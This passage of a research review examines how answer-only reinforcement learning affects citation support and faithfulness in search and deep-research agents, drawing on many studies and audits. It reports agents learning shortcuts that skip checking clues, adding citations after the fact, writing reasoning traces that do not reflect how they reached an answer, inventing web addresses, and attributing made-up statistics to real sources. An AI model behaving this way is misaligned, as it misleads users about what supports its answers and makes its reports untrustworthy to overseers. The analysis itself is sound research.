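The other is the penalty for moving too far from the original model. It applies to every token, including citations, so it discourages the model from changing how it cites. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* notes that developers can drop the penalty when a fixed rule checks the answers, which saves memory and computation. Zhang and colleagues' training formula doesn't include it. Even with the penalty, a model could at best keep citing as it did before this training, and the planting tests show that models often cite poorly to begin with.

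Developers of chat products also train on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will choose, and its predictions become the reward. This training could undo some of the damage from answer-only rewards if people preferred answers with well-supported citations, but they would have to notice when a citation is bad.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this with 303 people in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (AAAI 2025). Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which carried zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were the top Google results for the answer's text. For others, the researchers picked them at random from the citations for other participants' questions.

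Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, Ding and colleagues found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that random ones raised it by 0.27 points less than that. They conclude that even random citations increase trust.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Based on the two figures, random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points over no citations, not much more than either figure's standard error (0.09). The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave ten, so the true uncertainty is larger. Participants also trusted random citations less than relevant ones, which suggests that some noticed the difference.

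Few of them checked the citations, however. Participants could see a citation's address by moving the mouse over it, but they did this for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). They gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. The abstract describes this as a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", but participants chose what to check and may have checked the answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues had predicted the result for that reason, based on a theory that people monitor what they don't trust. When participants had checked an answer's random citations, the answer scored 7.55, not significantly different from answers with no citations. Checking a random citation also didn't clearly lower a participant's trust in later answers.

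A larger experiment gives better evidence that bad citations can raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. They randomly varied whether participants saw reference links, and whether those links were valid or were broken, invalid or made up. Links increased participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them by the same amount whether or not the links were valid. Wallat and colleagues had noted that nobody had yet shown that misleading citations increase trust. This experiment shows it for invalid links, but doesn't cover citations that support an answer without having played a part in producing it.

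Ratings of trust are not the same as choices between two answers, which are what preference training uses. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected such choices on a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous search-enabled models and voted for the better answer. The votes, more than 12,000 in all, covered 13 models in spring 2025. Miroyan and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the odds that one answer beats another from the differences between them:

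$$\ln \frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = s_A - s_B + \beta\, d$$

Here *s* is the overall strength of each model, *d* is the rescaled difference between the two answers on some feature, and β is how much that feature matters. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so between two equally strong models, an answer one rescaled unit ahead on citations would win about 55% of the time.

For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model read the cited pages and classify each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Users favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

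Other differences between the answers may partly explain these correlations. For example, users also preferred longer answers (β = 0.334), which have room for more citations. But a reward model trained on these votes would learn the correlations whatever their cause. It would give higher scores to answers with more citations, largely regardless of whether the citations were relevant. A model trained on those scores could then learn to add citations to finished answers (post-hoc attribution).

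Paid raters who open every source would do better than volunteers on a website. Even occasional checking could help, because it would consistently favor better-supported answers, whereas drift has no consistent direction. Suppose raters check one comparison in ten, always choose the better-supported answer when they do, and otherwise choose at random. The better-supported answer would win 55% of the time, and a reward model could learn that preference from enough comparisons.

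Preference training could improve citation support if raters check the sources. Even then, it can't directly reward citation faithfulness, which requires the model to have used the page it cites, because raters can't tell that from the text of an answer.

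## What answer-only training did to citations in search agents

In theory, an answer-only reward puts no consistent pressure on citations that don't affect the answer, but side effects could make them better or worse. There are few measurements of this in practice, partly because many agents trained this way don't write citations. *DR Tulu* (2025), which tests agents on long research reports, notes that the earlier open agents in its comparison don't write them.

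The agents that Zhang and colleagues trained are an exception, because they had to give a cited explanation in every rollout. The researchers also scored one agent's citations before and after answer-only training.

### The same agent before and after

Zhang and colleagues started from two open Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate good rollouts, then trained it on synthetic questions with an answer-only reward, limiting rollouts in this second stage to 64,000 tokens. They compared each agent at the end of the first stage with the same agent at the end of the second.

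On BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts, the larger agent's accuracy rose from 12.2% to 16.0%. To examine its citations, the researchers selected BrowseComp questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents in the comparison had solved. A language model split each question into single facts. The question about the journalist and the spy, for example, includes the facts that the spy had married another spy and that their child was arrested with a dissident group.

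A judge model then counted how many of these facts each response covered, where covering a fact meant naming the people, places or things involved, and how many of the covered facts the cited pages supported. A program then counted how many of the supported facts formed a chain leading to the answer.

| Average per question | Before answer-only training | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | −8% |
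| Facts covered, out of 10.1 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −6% |
| Covered facts that the cited pages support | 6.2 | 5.3 | −15% |
| Supported facts that connect to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | −11% |

The agent's citations supported 61% of the facts in a question before answer-only training and 52% afterwards, even though it answered these questions correctly both times.

The number of supported facts fell partly because the agent covered fewer facts after training. But the share of covered facts with a supporting citation also fell, from 78% to 71%. If that share had stayed at 78%, the number of supported facts would have dropped only to 5.8. Covering fewer facts therefore accounts for a loss of about 0.4 supported facts, and weaker support for about 0.5.

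ALCE scores the statements an answer contains, not what it leaves out, so only the weaker support counts as a decline in citation support by that measure. In the rollout about the Canadian road, for example, the agent's explanation consists of a few cited sentences about a highway, the scenic road and its transfer. It doesn't mention the hospital, the college or the bus depot in the question. An ALCE-style check could give those sentences full marks, while Zhang and colleagues would count most of the question's facts as missing.

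Of the 0.9 supported facts lost per question, about 0.4 were unrelated to the agent's answer, so losing them matters less.

### Why the questions have to stay the same

As an agent becomes more accurate, it correctly answers harder questions, which are usually harder to document. Average citation support among correct answers can therefore fall even if the agent cites as well as before.

Suppose an agent solves 12 questions out of 100 before training and 16 afterwards, which is close to the real figures. Before training, its citations support 6.2 facts per solved question. After training, they still support 6.2 facts on each of the original 12 questions, but only 3 on each of the four new ones. The new average is:

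$$\frac{12 \times 6.2 + 4 \times 3}{16} \approx 5.4$$

This is a fall of 0.8, almost as large as the one in the table, although nothing changed on the questions the agent could already solve. Zhang and colleagues ruled out this explanation by comparing the agents on the same questions.

However, these are the easy questions, at most the 12.2% of BrowseComp that the agent solved before answer-only training. The comparison leaves out the questions the agent got wrong and those it learned to solve, where support might be worse.

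The size of the fall is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many questions they used or give confidence intervals, and the comparison is based on one training run. The judge model's error rate on support, about 5%, was measured only on rollouts from before answer-only training. At that rate it would misjudge about 0.4 facts per question, which is less than half of the measured fall. But it might be less accurate on the trained agent's shorter explanations.

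The difference in reward most likely caused the fall. A second version of the agent practised on the same questions with the same limits, but its reward also counted supported facts. Its citations supported 6.6 facts per question, slightly more than before. This makes it less likely that further training of any kind would have had the same effect, though repeating both runs would make the case stronger.

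### Shorter searches

The answer-only agents also learned to search less. Early in training, they made fewer tool calls, which kept their rollouts within the limits. The number of calls then rose slightly before falling again. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents had settled on a shortcut of working from the last few clues in a question without checking the others. This is what one would expect if length limits discourage an agent from looking for support, but the researchers didn't train an agent without the limits, so they can't show how much the limits contributed.

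Tests with the token limit doubled to 128,000 show how the shortcut hurt performance. The table gives the 30-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on four sets of search questions.

| Questions | 64,000 tokens: before | 64,000 tokens: after | 128,000 tokens: before | 128,000 tokens: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 12.2% | 16.0% | 20.5% | 18.9% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 15.8% | 24.1% | 24.7% | 26.1% |
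| xbench-DeepSearch | 43.0% | 51.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| GAIA | 46.0% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 51.1% |
| Average | 29.3% | 35.6% | 37.6% | 37.0% |

Answer-only training raised accuracy on all four benchmarks at the length limit used in training, by an average of about six points. At twice that limit, it raised accuracy on two benchmarks and lowered it on two, and the average hardly changed. On BrowseComp, doubling the limit added 8.3 points before answer-only training but only 2.9 points after it. Much of what the agent learned was therefore how to finish within the original limit.

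At the longer length, the BrowseComp score fell from 20.5% to 18.9%, a small enough drop that it could be due to chance. The smaller agent's BrowseComp score rose from 14.1% to 14.7%, but its scores fell by about five points on GAIA and three on xbench-DeepSearch.

This limits what the experiment shows about accuracy and citation support moving in opposite directions. Accuracy rose and support fell at 64,000 tokens, the length at which the agents had solved the questions used to score citations. At 128,000 tokens, the same agent would have gained almost no accuracy, and its support on those questions would have been weaker if the habit persisted.

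The agent could still write a full account. When Zhang and colleagues asked it for long research reports, a judge model rated the reports higher after answer-only training (39.3 against 37.5), and the comprehensiveness score also rose. These ratings didn't cover citations, but they suggest that the agent left facts out of its BrowseComp explanations because training hadn't rewarded it for including them.

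### Three agents and their base model

Khan and Bhuyan measured citation faithfulness instead of support. They compared the search agents Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that other teams had trained to make all three. In their planting test, they added a few words of a model's answer to a passage and checked whether the model moved its citation there.

The table shows how much more often each agent's citations followed the planted words than the base model's did, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means the agent's citations were less faithful.

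| Questions | Base model's rate | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | −1.2 (−6.9 to 4.2) | +0.1 (−3.9 to 4.2) | +0.7 (−4.6 to 5.0) |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | +4.3 (−0.5 to 9.7) | −1.6 (−5.1 to 2.3) | +3.1 (−1.4 to 7.3) |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | −0.9 (−4.9 to 3.2) | −1.2 (−4.9 to 2.5) | +3.8 (−0.3 to 8.0) |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | +1.3 (−0.5 to 3.0) | +0.8 (−0.7 to 2.2) | +3.0 (1.2 to 4.8) |

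Eleven of the twelve intervals include zero, and no agent was detectably more faithful than the base model. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that answer-only rewards leave citation faithfulness "exactly where they found it", but their data can't support the word "exactly". They calculate that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points. On Natural Questions, seven points is half the base model's rate of unfaithful citations, so the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of a third. On RAGTruth, the base model's rate was 2.9%, so a seven-point improvement was impossible.

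The only clear difference is that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, with a rate of 5.9%, about twice the base model's. The p-value is 0.002 after adjusting for the three agents tested on each dataset and would be roughly 0.008 after adjusting for all twelve comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the difference was not significant when the researchers planted the words in unrelated passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search, so the answer reward may not be responsible.

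The models' results also covered different questions, because the researchers dropped each model's refusals and wrongly formatted answers. On RAGTruth, this left answers to 346 questions from R-Search and 291 from the base model, so at least 55 of R-Search's questions were missing from the base model's results. If those questions were harder to cite for, they could have raised R-Search's rate, just as harder questions can lower average support.

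The same problem could have made Search-R1 look better than it was. It declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. Khan and Bhuyan found no sign that it had skipped the hardest ones, but a comparison restricted to questions that all four models answered would remove the doubt.

During the test, all four models received the same five passages and could not search, so any difference came from how they cited and not from what they found. But the test therefore could not detect effects that arise during a search, such as an agent stopping before it has checked every clue, as Zhang and colleagues' agent had learned to do.

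Search-R1 also wrote no citations during training, so training could have changed its citations only as a side effect of changing its reasoning and answers. The theory would predict a result close to zero for such an agent, but we can infer little from it about agents that write citations throughout training.

Khan and Bhuyan also note that the design cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of extra training on retrieval questions, because the three agents differ from the base model in both. Separating them would require a version trained on the same questions without reinforcement learning.

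### Citing part of a page image

Not every study found weaker citations. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCite-RL*, trained agents to answer questions about images of document pages. Each agent searches for a page, crops the image to the relevant part, and then gives its answer along with a box drawn around the evidence. The box is the citation. To score it, the researchers compare the agent's box, *c*, with the correct one, *c*\*:

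$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|c \cap c^*|}{|c \cup c^*|}$$

This is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. A box that contains the right paragraph but is twice as large as it should be scores 0.5.

The researchers trained one version with a reward for accurate boxes and another without it. Even without the reward, they saw a "slight natural increase" in citation precision during training. They suggest that finding the answer and finding the evidence are partly the same skill.

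The scores at the end of training are less uniform. The table compares models that had only imitated good examples with models from a baseline called VRAG-RL, which then received reinforcement learning without a citation reward. Treating the two groups as before and after is an inference, based on VRAG-RL's scores matching those of the 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained without any citation rewards.

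| Model | Questions | Answer accuracy | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Wiki-VISA | 38.2% → 48.8% | 17.2 → 28.0 |
| 3 billion parameters | FinRAGBench-V | 7.2% → 10.8% | 14.2 → 25.2 |
| 3 billion parameters | MMLongBench-Doc | 18.7% → 24.7% | 15.6 → 19.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | Wiki-VISA | 45.8% → 54.2% | 18.7 → 20.6 |
| 7 billion parameters | FinRAGBench-V | 15.4% → 17.7% | 20.8 → 15.4 |
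| 7 billion parameters | MMLongBench-Doc | 23.4% → 31.6% | 19.4 → 13.0 |

Accuracy rose for both models on all three sets of questions. The smaller model's citations also improved on every set. The larger model's citations improved slightly on Wiki-VISA, the source of all the training questions, but became 26% and 33% worse on the two sets it hadn't trained on.

Less tidy boxes don't fully explain these losses. Zhao and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the boxed part of the page supported the answer. For the larger model, this score rose from 22.0% to 22.8% on Wiki-VISA. It fell from 20.9% to 12.4% on FinRAGBench-V and from 22.0% to 18.7% on MMLongBench-Doc, even though answer accuracy rose on both.

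The improvements also fit the theory. The agent crops the page before it answers, so a good crop can lead to a correct answer, and the reward can reinforce good crops. The final box benefits too because it lies within the last crop. The larger model may have been better at reading the answer from a whole page, which would make an accurate crop less important, but the researchers didn't test that.

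The training also rewarded retrieving the right page early, so it was not purely answer-only. The scores have no confidence intervals, and the citation scores for MMLongBench-Doc come from only 300 examples. Marking boxes on a single image is also a different task from choosing among dozens of web pages.

### How the agents search

An agent can cite only what it has found, so worse searching could lead to worse citations. *HaPRL* (2026) measured search quality in agents that examine images, scoring the search steps only in rollouts with a correct answer. The average score was almost unchanged after outcome-only training, at 82.08 compared with 81.99 before, but scores fell on two of the six question sets.

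On the hardest set, accuracy rose from 6.60% to 8.49% while the search score fell by 8.4% to 65.56. The paper concludes that an outcome reward "erodes" search because it gives lucky guesses the same credit as careful work.

This conclusion is much stronger than the evidence. The comparison covers whichever rollouts were correct, so the questions differ before and after training. The samples are also tiny, since the two percentages match 7 and 9 correct answers out of 106. If each question had one attempt and the original seven kept their average score, two new correct answers with search scores of about 45 would account for the whole fall. In that case, the agent may have guessed on the new questions, but its searching would not have got worse on the old ones.

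In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models as text-based agents with only an exact-match reward, then tested them on seven sets of questions. The agents sometimes repeated a query, wrote a search request that didn't work, or skipped the search and answered from memory. The 3-billion-parameter agent did at least one of these in 23% of its rollouts.

About 20% of those faulty rollouts still ended in a correct answer, compared with 52% of the others. Each of those correct answers would have earned the full reward in training. If an agent answered correctly without searching and then had to supply a source, the citation would be post-hoc attribution.

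An agent may repeat queries because a question is hard, so bad searching didn't necessarily cause the gap between 20% and 52%. Wang and colleagues also didn't test the models before training, so they found these habits after answer-only training but can't show that the training caused them.

### Reasoning traces

The same question arises about the reasoning that an agent writes between searches, known as its reasoning trace. Xu and colleagues, in *Beyond Correctness*, tested whether the traces of several released agents match what the agents do. Their tests cover three links:

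- whether each search query follows from the reasoning before it
- whether the reasoning after a search uses what the search returned
- whether the last stretch of reasoning contains the final answer

The table gives the results for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page.

| Agent | Accuracy | Query follows from reasoning | Reasoning uses the results | Answer appears in reasoning |
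|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 82% | 56% | 77% |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6% | 83% | 24% | 12% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 81% | 59% | 91% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 26% | 16% | 49% |

The agents' accuracy scores are within three points of each other, but their reasoning scores are far apart, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a trace describes what the agent did. Wang and colleagues built one of the agents, DeSA, to correct the bad search habits they had found. Xu and colleagues group it with agents trained on outcome rewards, but the first stage of its training rewarded it for retrieving text that contained the answer, so its low scores can't be attributed to answer-only training.

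Both versions of Search-R1 received the usual answer reward, but one also received a format reward for arranging its output in the required way. Average accuracy across seven sets of questions was almost the same, at 0.431 without the format reward and 0.436 with it. But the version with the format reward scored much lower on using search results (0.363 versus 0.608) and on whether its reasoning contained the answer (0.150 versus 0.808).

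Xu and colleagues read some of the traces to find out why. After receiving documents, the version with the format reward often wrote only that it needed to find something out, then issued another query without discussing them. It tended to continue until it ran out of searches and had to answer. Just before answering, it might write only that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then give the answer without explanation.

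This result is about reasoning traces, since neither version writes citations. A model can take an answer from a document without writing about it first, so the version with the emptier traces may have relied on its sources just as much. In that case, a citation to the right document would have been faithful despite the poor trace. A trace can also discuss a document in detail even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

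Both versions had also already received an answer reward, and the lower scores belong to the version with an additional reward, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison. It does show that answer accuracy can stay level while the written reasoning almost stops mentioning the answer. An answer reward evidently does little to prevent other parts of training from changing that reasoning.

### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

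Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used a causal test and measured models before and after training. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model with outcome-only rewards on 40 kinds of puzzles, including geometry problems and operations on grids of numbers. To find out whether the model relied on its reasoning, they cut the reasoning short at each token and measured how likely the model still was to give its final answer. The score is:

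$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the reasoning, *p*ₖ is the probability of the final answer after the first *k* tokens, and *p*_T is its probability after all of them. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. The score is zero if the model would have given the same answer with the same confidence at every point, which means its answer was fixed before the reasoning began.

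The score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. By the end of training, it was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. A second score, which measured whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone, fell on 17 tasks. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need to reason on many of the other tasks, so they trained it again to answer directly. On tasks where both scores ended up low, the model trained to answer directly was about five points more accurate on average. On the rest, the model trained with reasoning was 18 points more accurate. Outcome rewards therefore tended to preserve reasoning where it helped the model reach the answer.

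The same should apply to search, where an answer-only reward favours reading a page only if that helps the agent answer. But these puzzles have no sources or citations, so this is only an analogy. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a more general decline in models that answer questions about images, whose reasoning often became less faithful during training, but it didn't test citations either.

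The effect of outcome-only training also depended on the model's starting point. On eight of the lowest-scoring tasks, outcome-only training by itself reduced the CIR score from about 0.1 to 0.05, but the score ended at about 0.4 when the model had first imitated 64 reasoning traces from a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues' agents had also imitated a stronger model first, yet the larger agent's citations still supported fewer facts after answer-only training. Imitating good examples may do more to preserve reasoning that leads to the answer than to preserve citations that merely accompany it.

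## Citation support in deployed research agents

Zhang and colleagues compared their own models before and after answer-only training. Outsiders can't do the same with commercial research agents because companies rarely disclose how they train them. But outsiders can check the citations in an agent's reports and see whether support falls when the agent searches more or when a newer model replaces an older one.

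### An audit of 14 models

In the PwC study *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues gave 14 models a web search tool and asked them to write cited reports. The questions came from BrowseComp and *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of 100 PhD-level research questions. A program paired each sentence in a report with its citation. The researchers then checked whether the link worked, and used a language model to judge whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence.

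Onweller and colleagues call the last score "factual accuracy", but it measures citation support. The table shows nine of the models, none of which is current.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
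| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Citations almost always led to a working page on the right subject, but even with the best model, the page failed to support the claim about a quarter of the time.

The true support rates may be higher. The relevance judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page (roughly 800 words), and the paper doesn't state whether the support judge was given more. If it had the same limit, it would have marked facts that appear only further down the page as unsupported. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a citation meant for one sentence can fail several times.

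*DeepResearch Bench*'s own method also fetches each cited page and asks a model whether the page supports the statement. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) puts that method's results at 78% to 94%, far above most of the rates in the table. Those results are for earlier systems, so the difference in judges may not explain the whole gap.

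The sample also seems to be smaller than the 130 questions Onweller and colleagues describe. The rates they report for how often models produced a cited report include 83.3% and 96.7%, which are impossible with 130 questions, and all the rates fit 30. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

The researchers didn't report whether the answers were correct, even for BrowseComp, which has reference answers. The audit therefore can't show whether support fell as accuracy rose.

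### Searching more

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) that two of the models could make. The table shows how often the cited pages supported the claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
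| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Citation support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude, while at least 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages at every depth. Most of GPT-5.4's fall came in the first and last steps, with a drop of only nine points between 10 and 100 calls.

The starting rates are uncertain because the paper gives no sample sizes for this test. A rate of 78.6% could mean as few as 11 citations out of 14, and 80% could mean 4 out of 5. For 11 out of 14, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 92%.

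The results also don't fit well with the main audit, in which the leading commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls. If that is the number per question, GPT-5.4 should have scored between 17% and 37% in the audit, but it scored 48%. If it is the total for all the questions, each report took only a few calls, and Claude Opus 4.6 should have scored at least 74%, but it scored 54%.

The direction of the change is more convincing than its size, since citation support declined for both models, and fairly steadily for Claude. But a limit of two calls probably also led to shorter reports with simpler claims. Deeper searches may also find longer documents, and if the judge read only the start of each page, it would have missed more of the supporting text.

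### Newer versions of the same model

In the same audit, support fell from 77% to 54% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and from 59% to 48% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It rose from 52% to 59% between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. With about 30 reports per model, the two smaller changes could be due to chance. Model size didn't reliably predict support either, since Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Claude models, scored 17 points higher than Sonnet 4.5.

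Another benchmark gives the opposite result for Opus. *DRACO* (2026), from the search company Perplexity, has 100 tasks based on requests to the company's research agent, each with a checklist that experts helped write. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had the same search and coding tools. Opus 4.6 scored higher than 4.5 on both factual accuracy (57.9 versus 46.7) and citations (56.2 versus 42.1).

Both results could be right. A report mostly earns credit on DRACO's citation items by citing the right primary documents, such as a company's own filings. A newer model could choose better documents and still misstate what they contain. When Perplexity's agent switched to Opus 4.6, its accuracy score also rose, from 62.9 to 67.9, but its citation score rose only from 62.5 to 64.6.

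The share of academic references that models invent also doesn't consistently rise or fall in newer versions. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that it fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% with Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5.

### Tests of current systems

The most recent comparison, *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), scored nine research systems on 40 tasks in Chinese and English. One score measures how well a report meets the task's requirements, and another measures the quality of its sources and how well they support its claims.

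| System | Meets the task's requirements | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 93.6 | 83.6 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-6) | 93.1 | 86.1 |
| Kimi Researcher (Kimi K3) | 90.9 | 76.6 |
| Claude Research (Claude Opus 5) | 86.7 | 69.6 |
| MiniMax Agent (MiniMax M3) | 84.4 | 60.9 |
| DuMate Deep Research | 82.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 81.3 | 46.1 |
| GPT Researcher (GPT-5.5) | 78.9 | 59.1 |
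| Qwen Deep Research (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 70.2 | 39.6 |

The two rankings are nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.93. If better answers generally came with weaker evidence, the systems at the top of one ranking would be lower in the other. But the systems come from different companies, so the comparison can't show what happens to citations when one company improves its model.

The evidence score also isn't a support rate, because the judge looked up sources only for claims that might affect its verdict. When people compared 80 pairs of reports, the automatic evidence scores agreed with their preferences 59% of the time, the lowest of the five qualities tested.

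*DREAM* (2026) provides a counterexample among the three open-source agents it compared. The agent with the highest factuality score, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, had "near-absent citation discipline". The same model produced cited reports for 93% of questions in the PwC audit, so the software around a model can determine whether it cites at all.

Few tests score answers and citations on the same questions. *ProvenAI* does, though the system it tests isn't a commercial agent. 54% of the system's answers were correct, and it scored 72% for citing the right documents. It often found the right sources but gave the wrong answer, and it also gave some right answers without finding the right sources.

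*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) scored the factuality of individual claims in ChatGPT's answers. Claims supported by their own citations averaged 3.47, while claims supported only by search results that ChatGPT had retrieved but not cited averaged 3.33. A missing or misplaced citation was therefore a weak sign that a claim was false. The model may even have used the uncited page, in which case the citation was unfaithful.

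### Invented web addresses

A citation to a page that never existed can't support a claim. Rao and colleagues tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited in their answers to the *DeepResearch Bench* questions. They counted an address as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it.

By this measure, deep research agents, which search many times and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for models that used search to write an ordinary answer. But the test included only two deep research agents. Google's, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, below the average for ordinary search. The combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the two agents' addresses.

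Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 4.8% of the web addresses it cited when it answered with ordinary search. The research agent built on it invented a much larger share, and Rao and colleagues suggest that it may have blended parts of real addresses as it combined sources. They also suggest that OpenAI's agent may have been limited to citing pages it had visited. They couldn't check either explanation because the products are closed.

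Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but some could be too high because a real page that went offline before the archive saved it would count as invented. The systems date from 2025.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks whether an address works, and let them correct their citations before answering. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, often repeated bad addresses after the tool had flagged them.

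Nearly all the links in the PwC audit worked, but many of the pages didn't support the claims, so a link checker would have caught few of the bad citations.

### Where errors enter the pipeline

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a searcher extracts or summarises text from web pages, a researcher turns this material into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors through AI-Q and two other open-source systems.

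They compared what each agent wrote with what it had received, and sorted the errors into four types:

- The agent's input doesn't support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on input that had no citation.
- The input had a citation, but the agent left it out.
- The agent kept some citations but not all the ones the sentence needs.

In AI-Q's final reports, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation. Among the other systems, the rate was 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The table shows where AI-Q's errors came from.

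| Stage of AI-Q | Sentences or extracts with a mistake | Share of final-report errors traced to this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher: extracts from one page | 3.8% | 0% |
| Searcher: summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher: notes | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator: final report | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The trace attributed most errors to the orchestrator, although the orchestrator made mistakes less often than the researcher. This is partly because the trace starts from the final report and stops at the first stage where it finds a mistake. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the trace attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors that the orchestrator contributed to, and earlier stages may have contributed to some of them too.

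About 70% of the errors by MS-Agent's orchestrator involved missing or incomplete citations. The agent's input supported the sentence in those cases, so a reader may have seen a sound claim with a poor citation. In TrajectoryKit, which used a much smaller model at every stage, 95% of errors were claims that the agent's input didn't support. Its orchestrator often attributed made-up statistics to real sources. Even so, TrajectoryKit's reports scored about as well for overall quality as MS-Agent's.

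Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70% without lowering report quality. The standard errors are three to four points, so the improvement may be partly due to chance.

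### Four possible explanations

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall in support to information overload, in which a model given too much text mixes up which page contained which fact. Their depth test is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others, because agents that search more may also cite more pages and make harder claims.

Showing a model more of each source can improve citation support. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026), a model with 4 billion parameters wrote reports on 63 research questions. When the limit on the text it could see rose from 400 to 1,500 characters per source, citation support rose from 45% to 58%. Reading more pages might not have helped. The test stopped at 1,500 characters per source, so it doesn't show what happens with the amount of text an agent collects over 150 calls.

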